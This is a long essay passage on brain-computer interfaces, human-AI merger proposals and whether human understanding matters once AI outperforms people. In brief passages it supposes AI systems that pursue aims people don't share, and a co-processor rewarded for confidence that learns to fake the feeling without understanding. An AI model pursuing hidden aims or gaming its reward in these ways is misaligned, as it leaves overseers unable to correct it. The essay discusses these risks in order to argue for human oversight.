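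UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed participant moved four blocks in a set order in about six and a half minutes with the copilot, and couldn't do it without. The review gives his success rate on this task as 93 per cent. On a stricter version, in which he had to move one block and couldn't correct a mistake after putting it down, he succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and none of 32 without. Across all four participants, the copilot raised the number of successes in 112 attempts from 25 to 73.

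The person remembered which block came next, steered the arm towards it, watched the arm and corrected it when it went wrong. The software found the objects and handled all the gripping and lifting. If the researchers had replaced his brain signals with random ones, the arm might still have put some blocks on crosses, but it would have got the order right only by luck. His contribution should therefore be measured by whether each block went where he intended, rather than by how many blocks moved.

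The researchers chose the order in this experiment, but at home he would choose it. There are 576 ways to match four blocks to four crosses and order the moves, so his choice would convey only about 9 bits over the whole six and a half minutes, yet it would completely determine the outcome. However, he could choose only from goals the software recognised, so the copilot would hinder him if, for example, he wanted to push a block off the table.

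Commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), bioengineer Eduardo Fernández thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. Angle considers copilots useful for now but says they reduce people's agency by making the user a passenger in his own actions. The two men mean different kinds of control, because the participant kept control of the goal but gave up much of the control over the movement. Many people would accept that for pouring a drink but not for playing the piano.

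Fernández notes that the study also had only one patient, no control group and no everyday tasks. The researchers had tested two other paraplegic people for a day each, but went no further with them because the cap couldn't pick up clear enough signals when they tried to move their legs.

### Sending signals into the brain

The speech interfaces send no signals into the brain, so their users read the screen or listen to the voice like anyone else. Other devices do send signals in, and the most successful is the cochlear implant, which stimulates the auditory nerve and has given some hearing to more than a million people.

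Implants can also produce a sense of touch. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues connected sensors in the hand of a robot arm to electrodes in the brain of a paralysed man who controlled the arm with his thoughts. When he could feel the hand touch an object, the median time he took to pick things up and move them fell from about 21 seconds to 10.

Sight has been harder, but in a trial published in 2025, a retinal implant called PRIMA gave 26 of 32 people with a common form of age-related blindness a meaningful improvement in reading an eye chart after a year. That result makes Zheng and Meister's 2024 assessment look too gloomy. They wrote that everyone with a retinal implant was still legally blind, and suggested that a computer could describe the scene aloud instead. Angle says a spoken description is no substitute for seeing your children's faces, but it might still be more useful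 for crossing a busy room.

Memory prostheses come closest to affecting thought. They stimulate the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. Robert Hampson and colleagues tested one in 2018 on eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. While the patients tried to remember pictures, the researchers recorded one group of neurons and the group it sends signals to. They modelled how the first group's firing predicted the second's when a patient remembered correctly. On later trials, they used the model to calculate from the first group's firing how the second should fire, and stimulated the second group in that pattern. Patients' scores improved by about 37 per cent on a short-delay test and 35 per cent on a longer one.

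A later version had more mixed results. In 2024, Brent Roeder and colleagues used stimulation to try to strengthen 14 epilepsy patients' memories of particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. They compared each patient's memory for each kind of picture with and without stimulation, and found a significant change in about 22 per cent of these comparisons. Memory improved in nearly two-thirds of those and worsened in the rest.

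Even when this works, the patient has to look at the picture first, because the device only helps the brain keep information it has already taken in. That could be valuable to people with dementia or brain injuries.

No device has put a concept or an argument into someone's brain. No one knows which pattern of neural firing would make a particular doctor understand why codeine is dangerous for a patient with an overactive enzyme. The pattern would presumably have to fit what she already knew about morphine and breathing, and that knowledge is stored differently in every brain.

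Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills. A pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and hearing, and the recipient would still need practice to coordinate them all. Stimulation might speed up that practice. Jiang doesn't extend the argument to facts and abstract ideas, so a device could still, in principle, write those directly into the brain one day.

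### Neuralink and Merge Labs

Neuralink has shown that people can control computers with its implant. The device has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. Its first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the shoulders down and has used it since early 2024 to play chess and video games. Some threads slipped out of his brain within weeks, and his control of the cursor got worse. Neuralink said software changes more than made up for the loss.

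By November 2026, more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies. That month, US regulators allowed the company to begin LINK, which it calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implanted brain-computer interface. A pivotal trial is meant to provide the main evidence for approving a product. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial isn't approval of the implant, and that Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last. People with ALS may be eligible.

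Other plans have only been announced. On 3 December, Musk said that the first person would soon receive Blindsight, an implant that stimulates the brain's visual area with signals from a camera (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). It is meant to let blind people see spots of light that form a basic picture. Regulators gave it "breakthrough" status in 2024, but that only speeds up their review. Musk also hopes that symbiosis with AI will keep people relevant as machines improve, but Neuralink hasn't demonstrated anything like it.

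Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, is at a much earlier stage. It announced about $250 million of funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors, but no device and no results in people. It wants to use molecules that interact with neurons, and ultrasound to carry signals through the tissue, instead of putting electrodes in the brain. Ultrasound can already track brain activity through changes in blood flow, but these lag behind the neurons by a second or more, which is too slow to decode speech as it happens. The molecules would presumably have to produce a faster signal that ultrasound can detect.

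## Judging which brain couplings would keep the person thinking

In 2017, Sam Altman, who later co-founded Merge Labs, wrote that merging with machines was probably humanity's "best-case scenario". Other technologists have since made similar proposals, most of which describe the connection and the disasters it might prevent in more detail than what people would do once connected.

### What the proposals expect of people

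In *The Merge*, Altman argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become "one team". This might involve electrodes in the brain, or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thinks the merge has already begun, and in all three of his examples the machine directs the person: phones tell people what to do, social media determines how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He worries that humanity will be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a larger one and then has nothing left to do. He would prefer a successful merge, but he doesn't say what people would contribute to one.

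Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives people a clearer role, which is to make the decisions. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that superintelligence will run the world because it is so much more powerful than ordinary intelligence, so he would like it to be "human superintelligence" that lets people keep their agency and not be reduced to pets. He isn't sure how to get there and suggests exploring about ten paths at once. One is a brain-computer interface, which he has written could cut the delay between person and computer from seconds to milliseconds. It would also take less effort to have the computer gather facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Buterin doesn't say how much of the reasoning behind their decisions people would follow.

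In his 2026 TED talk, *Why humans should merge with AI*, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix compares merging with AI to a merger between two kinds of cell about two billion years ago. One of them became the mitochondria that supply complex cells with energy, and Phoenix wants people to "eat the AI" in a similar way. According to Recall's *Why Humans Should Merge with AI* (2026), a machine-made summary of the talk, he thinks implants with up to a million connections could let people learn a language in an afternoon or a new skill overnight. He expects AI to replace us if it stays separate.

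The analogy is less reassuring if people are the mitochondria. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own, far fewer than free-living bacteria, and they don't control what the cell does. Phoenix means people to be the host, but the history of the cell doesn't show that they would be. They could instead supply something the AI needs while it makes the decisions.

Phoenix predicts that people will hold out for a while, as they did with smartphones, then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with", as the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reported. Susan Schneider, who directs a centre on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University, rejects the idea that people must merge with AI to survive, calling this logic "very twisted" in a press report reposted by SoylentNews (2026).

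In a short Effective Altruism Forum post, Strad, a recent graduate, asks whether a merged person could follow the other intelligence's reasoning and whether being connected to it would give them control over it. The proposals leave both questions open.

### A bird inside an aeroplane

Buterin's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that people would have anything to contribute to a system that joined brains with AI. He asked which would fly faster, a pure machine or a machine built around a living bird that did some of the work. An aeroplane is so much more powerful than a bird that the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin expects a brain to slow down an AI in the same way, because the brain changes slowly and didn't evolve to connect to computers, while an AI system could think much faster and reprogram itself. The competition that pushes companies and governments to adopt AI would then push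 them to drop the human part. To prevent this, someone would have to ban AI that works without people, which Wiblin called "a heavy lift". He also thinks dangerous AI may arrive long before brain-computer interfaces do.

Buterin replied that flight is easy to define for a program, so engineers can improve a design with almost no knowledge of society. But success in the human world often depends on politics, including deceiving people and noticing when they deceive you. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly in response to such pressures, which would make people well adapted to them. He also said that AI developers are already building an aeroplane around a bird, because they train their systems on enormous amounts of human-made text and video.

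The point about training shows that AI needed human work, but not that it needs a living person afterwards. Someone who has learned how wings work by studying birds no longer needs the birds. The point about politics is stronger, but it gives a reason to keep the human part only while people remain better at politics than a machine that has learned from their conversations. Buterin conceded that his argument might hold only in the short term.

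Wiblin's analogy also covers only the bird's effect on the aeroplane's speed, not its effect on where the aeroplane goes. A passenger adds no speed, but the aeroplane flies to London rather than Lisbon because she wants to go there. If what people want is too complicated to write down in advance, even a very capable machine may have to keep asking them.

This would make the person like the patient in an eye test, whose answers determine the prescription even though he knows no optics. The person would keep some agency, but "human superintelligence" seems the wrong name for this arrangement, since the machine would do nearly all the reasoning. And if the machine learned to predict the person's answers perfectly, replacing her with its predictions would not change the result.

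### Cyborg horses

*Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price* (Olson, 2026) reported that Elon Musk hopes brain implants will let people keep pace with superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt AI research because they think superintelligence would be disastrous, say this won't work. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book If Anyone Builds It, compares enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Ford Model T. They accept that a cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car, but say the racing car would come first, even if people had started work on the horse twenty years before the first mass-market car.

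They expect brain interfaces to arrive late for several reasons. Screens already carry information from the internet into the brain, and the visual system is good at absorbing words. To teach people faster than reading does, an implant would have to connect new information to their existing thoughts, implicit beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores these. Keyboards, mice and steering wheels are also hard to beat for sending commands. Even if someone with an implant could run ten computers at once, an AI system might run a million.

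The analogy with horses and cars is weaker because AI could speed up research on the brain, whereas horses and cars were separate technologies. The conclusion may still hold, since AI good enough to solve the hard problems of brain interfaces would probably already be well ahead of people. People could then catch up only if somebody held the AI back. Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that brain research could help AI, because a partial understanding of how the brain stores thoughts might give AI researchers useful ideas before it led to a working implant.

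The analogy is about who wins a race. A horse with better legs would still be faster than it was before, and a person with a better brain might understand more than she used to, even if a machine understood far more. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people smarter for a related reason, which is that smarter people might find a way out of the danger. So their objection is strong against using implants to keep up with AI, but it has little force against using them to think better.

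Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will need to fuse with machines to maintain a "collective grasp on the world". "Grasp" here could mean control or understanding, and a brain coupling that provides one may not provide the other.

### Inside the skull, outside the person's thinking

In September 2026, the inventor Ray Kurzweil joined Subsense, a company developing an interface based on nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. He said that "we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain", according to Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026). But if a phone did the same calculations inside someone's skull as it had in her pocket, she wouldn't be doing any more of the thinking.

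Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, offer a scale that depends on what the person's brain ends up doing. They explain it with the example of translation:

| Position on the scale | How the person uses a translation program | What happens without the program |
|---|---|---|
| **Externalised** | Sends off a whole text and receives a finished translation | She translates no better than before |
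| **Extended** | Works with the program regularly, decides which passages to give it and corrects its mistakes | The benefit disappears |
| **Internalised** | Studies the program's translations and learns to use its methods herself | She keeps the benefit |

They call the tool in the middle row a cognitive extender. By their definition, a person who loses an extender performs no better than before they had it. Suppose a translator scores 60 out of 100 alone and 90 with a program. If she later loses the program and scores 60 again, it was an extender. If she scores 50, it was an extender that also weakened her own skill. A score of 75 would mean she had internalised half of the program's benefit.

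People can use an extender without understanding most of it, just as they can use a calculator by learning only what the buttons do. This makes extension more flexible than internalisation, which may fail completely if AI develops concepts that humans can't grasp. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expected that someone who knew a little of two languages could translate between them much better with a program than either the person or the program could alone. This was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, because a person and a machine together often do worse than the machine alone once the machine is better at the task.

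Companies also have reasons to keep customers reliant on their tools, since people who have internalised a skill may stop paying for the tool. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that profit and mental laziness could make extensions grow faster than users' own abilities, until the users lose control. They recommend designing extensions so that people can remove them without being disabled, though this is harder to do with a brain implant than with an app.

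### Six kinds of coupling

Couplings are easier to judge when sorted by what passes between the person and the machine, which none of these proposals does. An evaluator can ask where the reasoning happens and whether the person can manipulate the ideas, images or quantities it uses to represent the problem. The evaluator should also ask whether the ability stays in the brain after the device is gone, and whether the person can notice errors.

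| What passes through | Where does the reasoning run? | Can the person manipulate its representations? | Does the ability stay in the brain? | Can the person notice errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commands out, results back** | The person chooses the command, and the machine may do the rest | Her own, but often not the machine's | Only what she did herself | Wrong commands, yes; wrong results, only if she knows the subject |
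| **Answers written in** | In the machine | No | She may remember the answer | Probably less easily than on a screen |
| **New senses or representations** | Largely in the brain | Yes, if they respond to what she tries | Perhaps, with practice | If she has another source to compare |
| **Support for memory and learning** | In the brain | Yes | What she learned should stay | About as well as before, unless the device strengthens a mistake |
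| **Shared computation** | In both | Unclear | Perhaps partly | Unclear |
| **Greater biological capacity** | In the brain | Yes | Yes | Perhaps better than before |

The most common devices today carry commands out of the brain, and their users may or may not be doing the thinking. Noland Arbaugh uses his Neuralink implant to play chess. He does the thinking when he works out a move and puts the cursor on it, but a chess engine would be doing it if he copied its moves, even though the implant would carry the same signals. An evaluator therefore has to look at what the computer does with the commands. Phoenix's example, in Recall's summary, is sending a file to a colleague just by thinking about it, which would save a few clicks but leave the sender's understanding unchanged.

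### An answer that arrives as a thought

Suppose Reid, the doctor who took the pharmacist's word about codeine, has an implant that can put beliefs in his mind. He wonders whether to prescribe codeine, and immediately believes that it would harm this patient because the man's CYP2D6 is abnormal. The pharmacist had told him the same thing, so the implant is only a faster way of taking someone's word, and Reid is still unprepared for another patient whose CYP2D6 hardly works.

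Reid could even be worse off than when he relied on the pharmacist. He knew the pharmacist's warning came from someone else, so he could ask for the reason or get a second opinion. A belief from the implant might come without a voice or any memory of a conversation, and feel like his own conclusion. According to Recall, Phoenix expects people's own thoughts to become harder to tell from the AI's. That would be a serious defect for a doctor. If the implant mistook a slow enzyme for a fast one, Reid might not realise that the belief came from a source he could question.

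People already overestimate how well they understand zips and toilets because these are easy to use. An answer that arrives effortlessly in the middle of someone's own reasoning could easily create the same illusion. Nobody has been able to test this yet. A sensible precaution would be for the implant to mark each answer it supplied, perhaps with a faint tone, and keep a list for Reid to check later.

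The extra speed probably wouldn't help him much, either. Suppose it takes him five seconds to read the pharmacist's warning and ten minutes to work out what it means for other patients. Instant delivery would save less than 1 per cent of the total time.

A defender could reply that Reid would ask more questions if asking were effortless. He could find out what the enzyme does, then what happens if it is slow, then whether the kidneys matter, and put the explanation together himself. This is close to what Licklider wanted, and it could be very useful to a curious doctor. But asking only for the answer would also be effortless, and many students did that even when they had to press a button marked "See Solution".

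A more ambitious device could write in the whole explanation. Suppose it changed Reid's brain so that he connected the enzyme, the morphine and the slow breathing as Shah does. With the implant turned off, he could explain the danger, predict what a slow enzyme would do and find the mistake in a colleague's note. He would then understand codeine, however he had come to. (Stuart might withhold some credit, since he hadn't worked for it, but his patients would be just as safe.)

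A device like that would teach Reid instead of answering him, so it belongs at the internalised end of the scale. It would also be far harder to build, because nobody knows how to fit new facts to what Reid's brain already holds. Even if a million electrodes gave engineers more places to write to, they still wouldn't know what to write.

### Leaving more of the work to the brain

A new sense could help someone reason without giving her the conclusion. Suppose Shah has an implant that makes her feel pressure, which rises with the predicted amount of morphine in a patient's blood. She can adjust the dose and the enzyme's speed by imagining herself turning two dials. When she speeds up the enzyme, the pressure rises, and she has to work out why. Shah is manipulating a model, much as users of the font tool manipulate letters. With enough practice, she might be able to imagine the pressure without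 the implant, as skilled abacus users picture the beads.

But the model might leave out the kidneys, and then the pressure would be too low for a patient whose kidneys were failing. Shah might find it harder to doubt a feeling than a number on a screen. She would need to know what the model left out and have some way to check it, such as a blood test.

A prosthesis that supports the brain's own memory carries less risk of replacing the patient's thinking, because the patient still has to do any reasoning. Patients should keep what they learned after a surgeon removes the device, though they would lose its help with new memories. But the device could strengthen a mistake as easily as a fact. If Shah had misread a drug's name, she might become very sure of the wrong one. She might also remember a great deal without being able to apply it.

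*Towards Neural Co-Processors for the Brain* (Rao, 2018) describes a much closer partnership. A neural co-processor records brain activity and passes it to an artificial neural network, which calculates a pattern of stimulation to send back. The network keeps adjusting the stimulation to improve performance on a task, while the brain adjusts its response. Rao's main example is restoring movement after a stroke or spinal injury. He also suggests using co-processors to recover lost memories, weaken traumatic ones, improve the senses, and augment the brain's knowledge, skills and ability to learn.

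Nobody had validated such a device in animals or people when Rao wrote. *Neural Co-Processors for Restoring Brain Function* (2022) used a computer simulation of the brain areas that control grasping to explore how a co-processor could learn to restore a lost function and adapt as the brain changed. The simulation was groundwork for experiments on living brains and provides no evidence that a co-processor would help anyone reason.

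With a co-processor, it may be unclear where the reasoning happens, because the brain and the network keep responding to each other. An evaluator could still measure what each contributes. If scrambling the signals from the brain made no difference to the results, the person would be contributing nothing to them. Turning the network off would show what the person could do alone. The evaluator should repeat this test a few weeks later, because the brain will have adapted to the device and may need time to readjust.

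Much would also depend on what the designers reward. For grasping, they can reward the network whenever the hand picks up a cup. If they rewarded it for correct answers about drugs, the network might learn to work out the answers itself and write them into the brain. If they rewarded a feeling of confidence, it might learn to produce that feeling without any understanding. It would be better to reward the network for how well the person handles new cases with it turned off. But those tests are slow, so they would provide far fewer scores to learn from than grasping, which the hand can attempt hundreds of times a day.

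Increasing the capacity of the brain itself would do best on all four questions. This isn't strictly a coupling, since it needn't leave a machine attached, but Altman expects genetic enhancement and Buterin includes biological improvements in his plan. A person who could hold more steps in mind might understand a proof that nobody can follow today. She would still have to study it, and she might also be better at rationalizing her mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who support this kind of research, admit that the technology for enhancing humans is in its infancy.

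Designers can test some of these ideas without operating on anyone. They could give one group of doctors finished answers about codeine on a screen, and another group a model with sliders for the dose and the speed of the enzyme. Both groups would then answer questions about new patients with the screen off. If the sliders didn't improve the doctors' understanding, a faster connection to the same model probably wouldn't either. If they did, an implant would have to outperform the sliders by enough to justify brain surgery.

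## Whether it matters that people understand

A doctor might ask why she should bother to understand codeine, even if an implant could help her. The break-even calculation suggests that the more reliable a machine is, the less useful it is to understand its work, at least for catching errors. Suppose a system hardly ever makes mistakes, has good goals and is far more capable than its users. Would it matter if none of them understood its results?

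In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but never explains its answers. It could supply a vaccine against a new virus, for example. They think that most people would and should use the vaccine, but that a world relying on the oracle would still have lost something. They assume that AI is better at science than people, but not that it shares human values. If it does share them, it is harder to argue that human understanding matters.

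### Correcting and governing a machine

One of their arguments has three premises:

- A system that has been accurate so far may fail in new conditions, or may pursue aims that people don't share.
- People need a way to find this out that doesn't depend entirely on the system.
- Only people who understand the system's results can provide one.

The history of scurvy shows why understanding could matter. The Royal Navy nearly eliminated the disease after 1795 by giving sailors lemon juice, though nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less of the vitamin. Steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop, so hardly anyone noticed the problem until an Arctic expedition fell ill in the 1870s. Someone who understood why lemons worked would have seen the danger in advance.

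But people can sometimes find out that a remedy has failed even if they don't understand how it works. The Navy could have tried the limes on a long voyage and counted the sick. Counting usually reveals a failure only after some harm, so understanding matters most when a single failure would be irreversible.

A reliable, well-meaning system would have warned the Navy about the limes. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this argument would count for less if people could verify that an AI system shared their aims. But people living with such a system would need evidence that it did.

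Heidari and Mohseni's argument from self-government applies even if the AI has no faults. A society governs itself only if its members decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni compare an AI system that perfectly predicts what people would decide to one that predicts an election. Even a correct prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

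This is convincing about who should decide, but people can decide well without understanding everything. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) points out that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a technology well enough for their own responsibilities. If an AI system designs a new kind of power station, people living nearby need to know what it will cost and who will bear the risks. They can vote sensibly without knowing why its fuel is stable, but they should know enough to ask about options the system didn't mention, because even an honest summary leaves things out.

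### Kant's guardians

An older argument applies even to perfect advice. In *What is Enlightenment?* (1784), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant described "tutelage" as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's direction. His examples were a person who relies on a book to understand for him, a pastor to have a conscience for him and a physician to decide his diet. Kant wrote, "I need not think, if I can only pay," and people who subscribe to an AI assistant could reason the same way.

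Kant assumes that adults should direct their lives by their own reason. If someone follows advice based on reasons she can't grasp, another's reason is directing her life, so she remains in tutelage however good the advice is.

There are two good replies. The first is that Kant criticises people for staying in tutelage when they can reason well enough to leave it but lack the courage. If the oracle's vaccine is too complicated for any human mind, nobody is at fault for not understanding it. The second is that people use their own reason when they decide whom to rely on. Reid followed the pharmacist's advice about codeine because pharmacists are usually right about drugs, and he understood that reason.

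Kant thought an army officer must follow orders but must be free to publish criticisms of the military as a scholar. This suggests that people can follow a machine without giving up their autonomy, as long as they can question it. But the officer can make useful criticisms only because he understands military service. If nobody understood medicine, people could offer few useful criticisms of the oracle's treatments, even if they were free to make them.

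Kant was stricter about later generations. He argued that a church council had no right to bind its successors to an unchangeable creed, even by oath. He allowed that a man may postpone his own enlightenment for a short time, but said that renouncing it for posterity would "trample on the rights of mankind". By the same reasoning, people today could let an AI system run their hospitals, but they shouldn't close the medical schools that would teach their grandchildren enough to question it.

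### Understanding as an achievement

Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding is valuable regardless of how people use it. Carter and Gordon explain in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem* that he claims understanding why something is so always involves a strong cognitive achievement, and that achievements are valuable for their own sake. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Nature and Value of Knowledge*, he thinks this is why people value understanding in a way that they don't value knowledge. If he is right, a world where nobody understood anything would lack something valuable even if everyone in it were healthy and safe.

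A machine can't supply this value on a person's behalf, any more than it can get fit for her. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that understanding belongs to the recipient, so an AI system's discovery doesn't by itself give anyone understanding. They suggest that society could pay people to make discoveries comprehensible, even if this didn't improve the discoveries.

The weak premise is that understanding is *always* an achievement. The person who heard "traffic" understood at once why her friend was late, which is hardly an achievement. The philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that achievements must be difficult. If she is right, Pritchard's argument covers only understanding that takes some effort. An implant that instantly made Reid understand codeine would then give him all the practical benefits of understanding without the value of achieving it.

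In their other arguments, Heidari and Mohseni care less about who does the work. Heidari discloses that the wording of their definition of human understanding came from Claude's suggestions, with minor changes. Their test allows this because it requires that people be able to explain and defend a claim without the machine, regardless of who wrote the first draft.

The achievement argument also doesn't show that people have to understand machines' latest discoveries. A student who works out for herself why there are infinitely many primes has achieved something, although Euclid proved it more than two thousand years ago. People still study chess and Go, although machines play both better. So people could still achieve plenty intellectually even if nobody understood the latest medicine. Those who want people at the frontier of research need a further reason, such as the special value of being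 first to discover something.

### Pets, children and lions

Buterin objects that people would become dependants of their machines, or "pets". In the 80,000 Hours interview, he raised this worry even about a future in which AI neither kills people nor supports a totalitarian government. If any competition remained, whoever handed all their decisions to machines would win.

Buterin (2026), in *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, says AI should be a "bicycle for the mind". A cyclist goes further than a walker but still has to pedal. He also sympathises with people who feel uneasy about AI doing everything for them. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discuss why learning and thinking for yourself may matter even more as AI improves.

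Wiblin wasn't sure that dependence would be so bad. As a child he hadn't understood what his parents were doing, but they had created a safe place for him to play, and he had enjoyed it. He could imagine adjusting to a similar life as an adult, with AI systems as the parents. His argument assumes that adults, as much as children, can live good lives without understanding or controlling what sustains them.

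Buterin replied that many people would rather live harshly as lions than peacefully as sheep. His evidence was that people with more than ten million dollars often keep working when they could retire. Wiblin suspected that such people are overrepresented in the news, and that many others are happy with a quiet family life. Neither had any survey data. The millionaires' choice to keep working is also poor evidence about whether people value understanding, since they may be working for influence or status.

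Childhood is a better argument for accepting dependence than for accepting ignorance. A six-year-old doesn't understand her parents' mortgage, but she spends much of the day finding out how things work, and that is part of what makes childhood good. Childhood also ends, and people might feel differently about a happy one if they knew the child would never be able to take over from her parents or judge what they had done.

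On the other hand, understanding something doesn't by itself give people power over it. A prisoner can understand how the lock on his cell works and still be unable to open it. If Buterin wants people to have a say in the future, they will need to have power over the machines as well as understand what they do.

### Saving thought for decisive moments

Sceptics' best-known line comes from the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote in 1911 that it is a mistake to say people should make a habit of thinking about what they are doing. He argued that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform "without thinking about them" (quoted by MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics).

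Whitehead was writing about mathematical symbols. Good notation lets people do by eye, almost mechanically, some steps in an argument that would otherwise take hard thought. In a longer extract reproduced in *QOTD* (Schneider, 2018), he compares thinking to cavalry charges in a battle, which are limited in number, need fresh horses, and should be made only at decisive moments.

This supports handing a great deal over to machines, including most arithmetic. But Whitehead wanted to save thought for the occasions that most need it, and if machines handle those too, people never use the thought they saved. A sceptic could answer that people don't need to think on those occasions if machines succeed without them. That is sensible if thinking matters only for its results, but Pritchard denies this, and nothing in Whitehead's comparison of thought to cavalry shows that he is wrong.

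### Present dependence on experts

Sceptics can also point out that most people understand very little of what keeps them alive. Someone can drink clean water all her life without knowing how a treatment plant works. Hardwig observed that scientists rely on one another too. If so many people do well without understanding, perhaps it wouldn't matter if everyone did without it.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that when people rely on a human expert, as Reid relied on the pharmacist, somebody in the community still understands the subject. Few doctors today could derive the physics behind their scanners, but specialists still understand it. AI could take over a task without leaving any such specialist. It could also take over the checking that would normally reveal the loss of understanding.

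If the machine can explain its results, people could still train new specialists whenever they wanted. But if its results are too complex for anybody to follow, nobody can become a specialist, and we can learn little about what would happen from our experience of relying on human experts. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns of a dependency with "no obvious exit", in which people need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them.

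The sceptic has a better precedent in medicine. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Both treatments left patients much better off. But doctors understood a lot about their patients. Anaesthetists, for example, knew why a patient had to keep breathing and what to do if he stopped.

So the sceptic is right that individuals can live well without understanding most things, and that a society can tolerate some gaps that nobody fills. But we can't infer from this what would happen if those gaps became widespread. If we assume a perfectly reliable system, it would prevent the obvious disasters, and people might be healthier than ever. They would still have lost much of their ability to judge what the system was doing for them, along with the achievement of working things out themselves.

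### Cures before explanations

The sceptic's strongest argument is that people can die while we wait to understand something that already works. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a month, and researchers would need two years to find out why it works. If doctors waited for the explanation, 24,000 people would die. No plausible value of understanding could justify those deaths. Doctors may face this choice more often. In July 2026, Semafor reported that a new generation of drugs was coming from brute-force analysis of huge datasets rather than elegant hypotheses.

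Heidari and Mohseni agree that doctors should use the drug once clinical trials show that it works. They would label the finding "verified" but not yet "understood", and give priority to explaining findings whose failure would be damaging or hard to reverse. In an emergency, researchers could leave the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI, provided the people affected or their representatives had approved this democratically. Seeking that approval could cause delays in a fast-moving epidemic, so it would be better to agree in advance on what counts as an emergency.

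These rules deal with most of the objection, but not all of it. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent on explaining a drug that already works is money not spent on finding another. When scientists find the drugs, time they spend explaining an old one also delays the next. But if AI systems find nearly all new drugs, a biologist who spends a year understanding last year's drug delays hardly anything, because she wouldn't have found the next one anyway. Laboratory time and computing power would still be scarce, so a society might reasonably decide to explain only some of its medicines.

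### A few people, or everyone

Nobody can understand everything, so a more realistic aim is for different people to understand different things. Zhu and colleagues say that a group understands something collectively if its members' understanding fits together and they can find and combine the expertise they need, examine disagreements, and keep all this going as members leave. By this standard, a library of correct answers isn't understanding. Heidari and Mohseni cite Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes an empty idea if no member has to grasp anything.

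Whether it is enough for a few people to understand something depends on why understanding matters. The value of being able to learn it, when nobody has yet done so, also depends on why understanding matters.

| Why understanding matters | If only a few people understand | If nobody does, but people could learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Correcting the machine** | Often enough, if they are independent of one another and others can question them | Too late if the machine fails before anyone has learned |
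| **Governing it** | Enough for technical details, but voters still need to understand the consequences | Enough only if people learn before they decide |
| **Autonomy** | Little help to everyone else | Better, because people can stop relying on the machine's word |
| **Achievement** | Valuable to those few | Nothing achieved yet |
| **Avoiding dependence** | A way out, if they can teach others | A way out only if people can learn without the machine |

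Kant would have disliked having a small class of experts understand the machines on everyone's behalf, because the guardians he complained about were human too. He would also have disliked people being able to understand the machines but not bothering to, since he accused such people of laziness. That charge seems too harsh for someone who skips pharmacology to learn the violin, but it is fair for someone who never uses her own judgement on anything important.

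An option to learn can also disappear while everyone assumes it is still there. If no one has studied a subject for fifty years, there may be no teachers left and no students with the necessary background. An AI tutor could help, but people could then question the AI only with what it had taught them. A society could test whether the option still exists by choosing a few important results at random each year and paying a group of students to learn them. If the students can't explain those results after several years, the option to learn them is gone.

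### Continued or replaced

These views lead to different verdicts on a future in which people are healthy and happy but understand nothing of what their machines do. On Wiblin's view, humanity would have retired, its work done. Anyone who values self-government would say that humans had survived but machines had replaced them in charge. Someone who cares about achievement would say that machines had replaced people in research, but that a child who worked out why ice floats would still be achieving something, as before. Kant's argument suggests that these people would be in a second childhood, which they could still leave unless someone had made that impossible.

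Heidari and Mohseni place the break at the point where one generation can no longer teach the next to explain and question what it relies on. Their account allows for people to change. A medieval farmer would find modern people very strange, but an unbroken line of teachers and students connects the two.

That line might even continue through people who had merged with machines. Heidari and Mohseni insist that the understanding has to be human, but they also say that communities decide who counts as a member and have changed their minds about this before. A merged person who could explain a new medicine, answer for her claims and teach others would have a good case for membership. But if the machine did all the reasoning, she would have continued only in the sense that Wiblin's contented children would, and she might not be able to tell by introspection whether this had happened.
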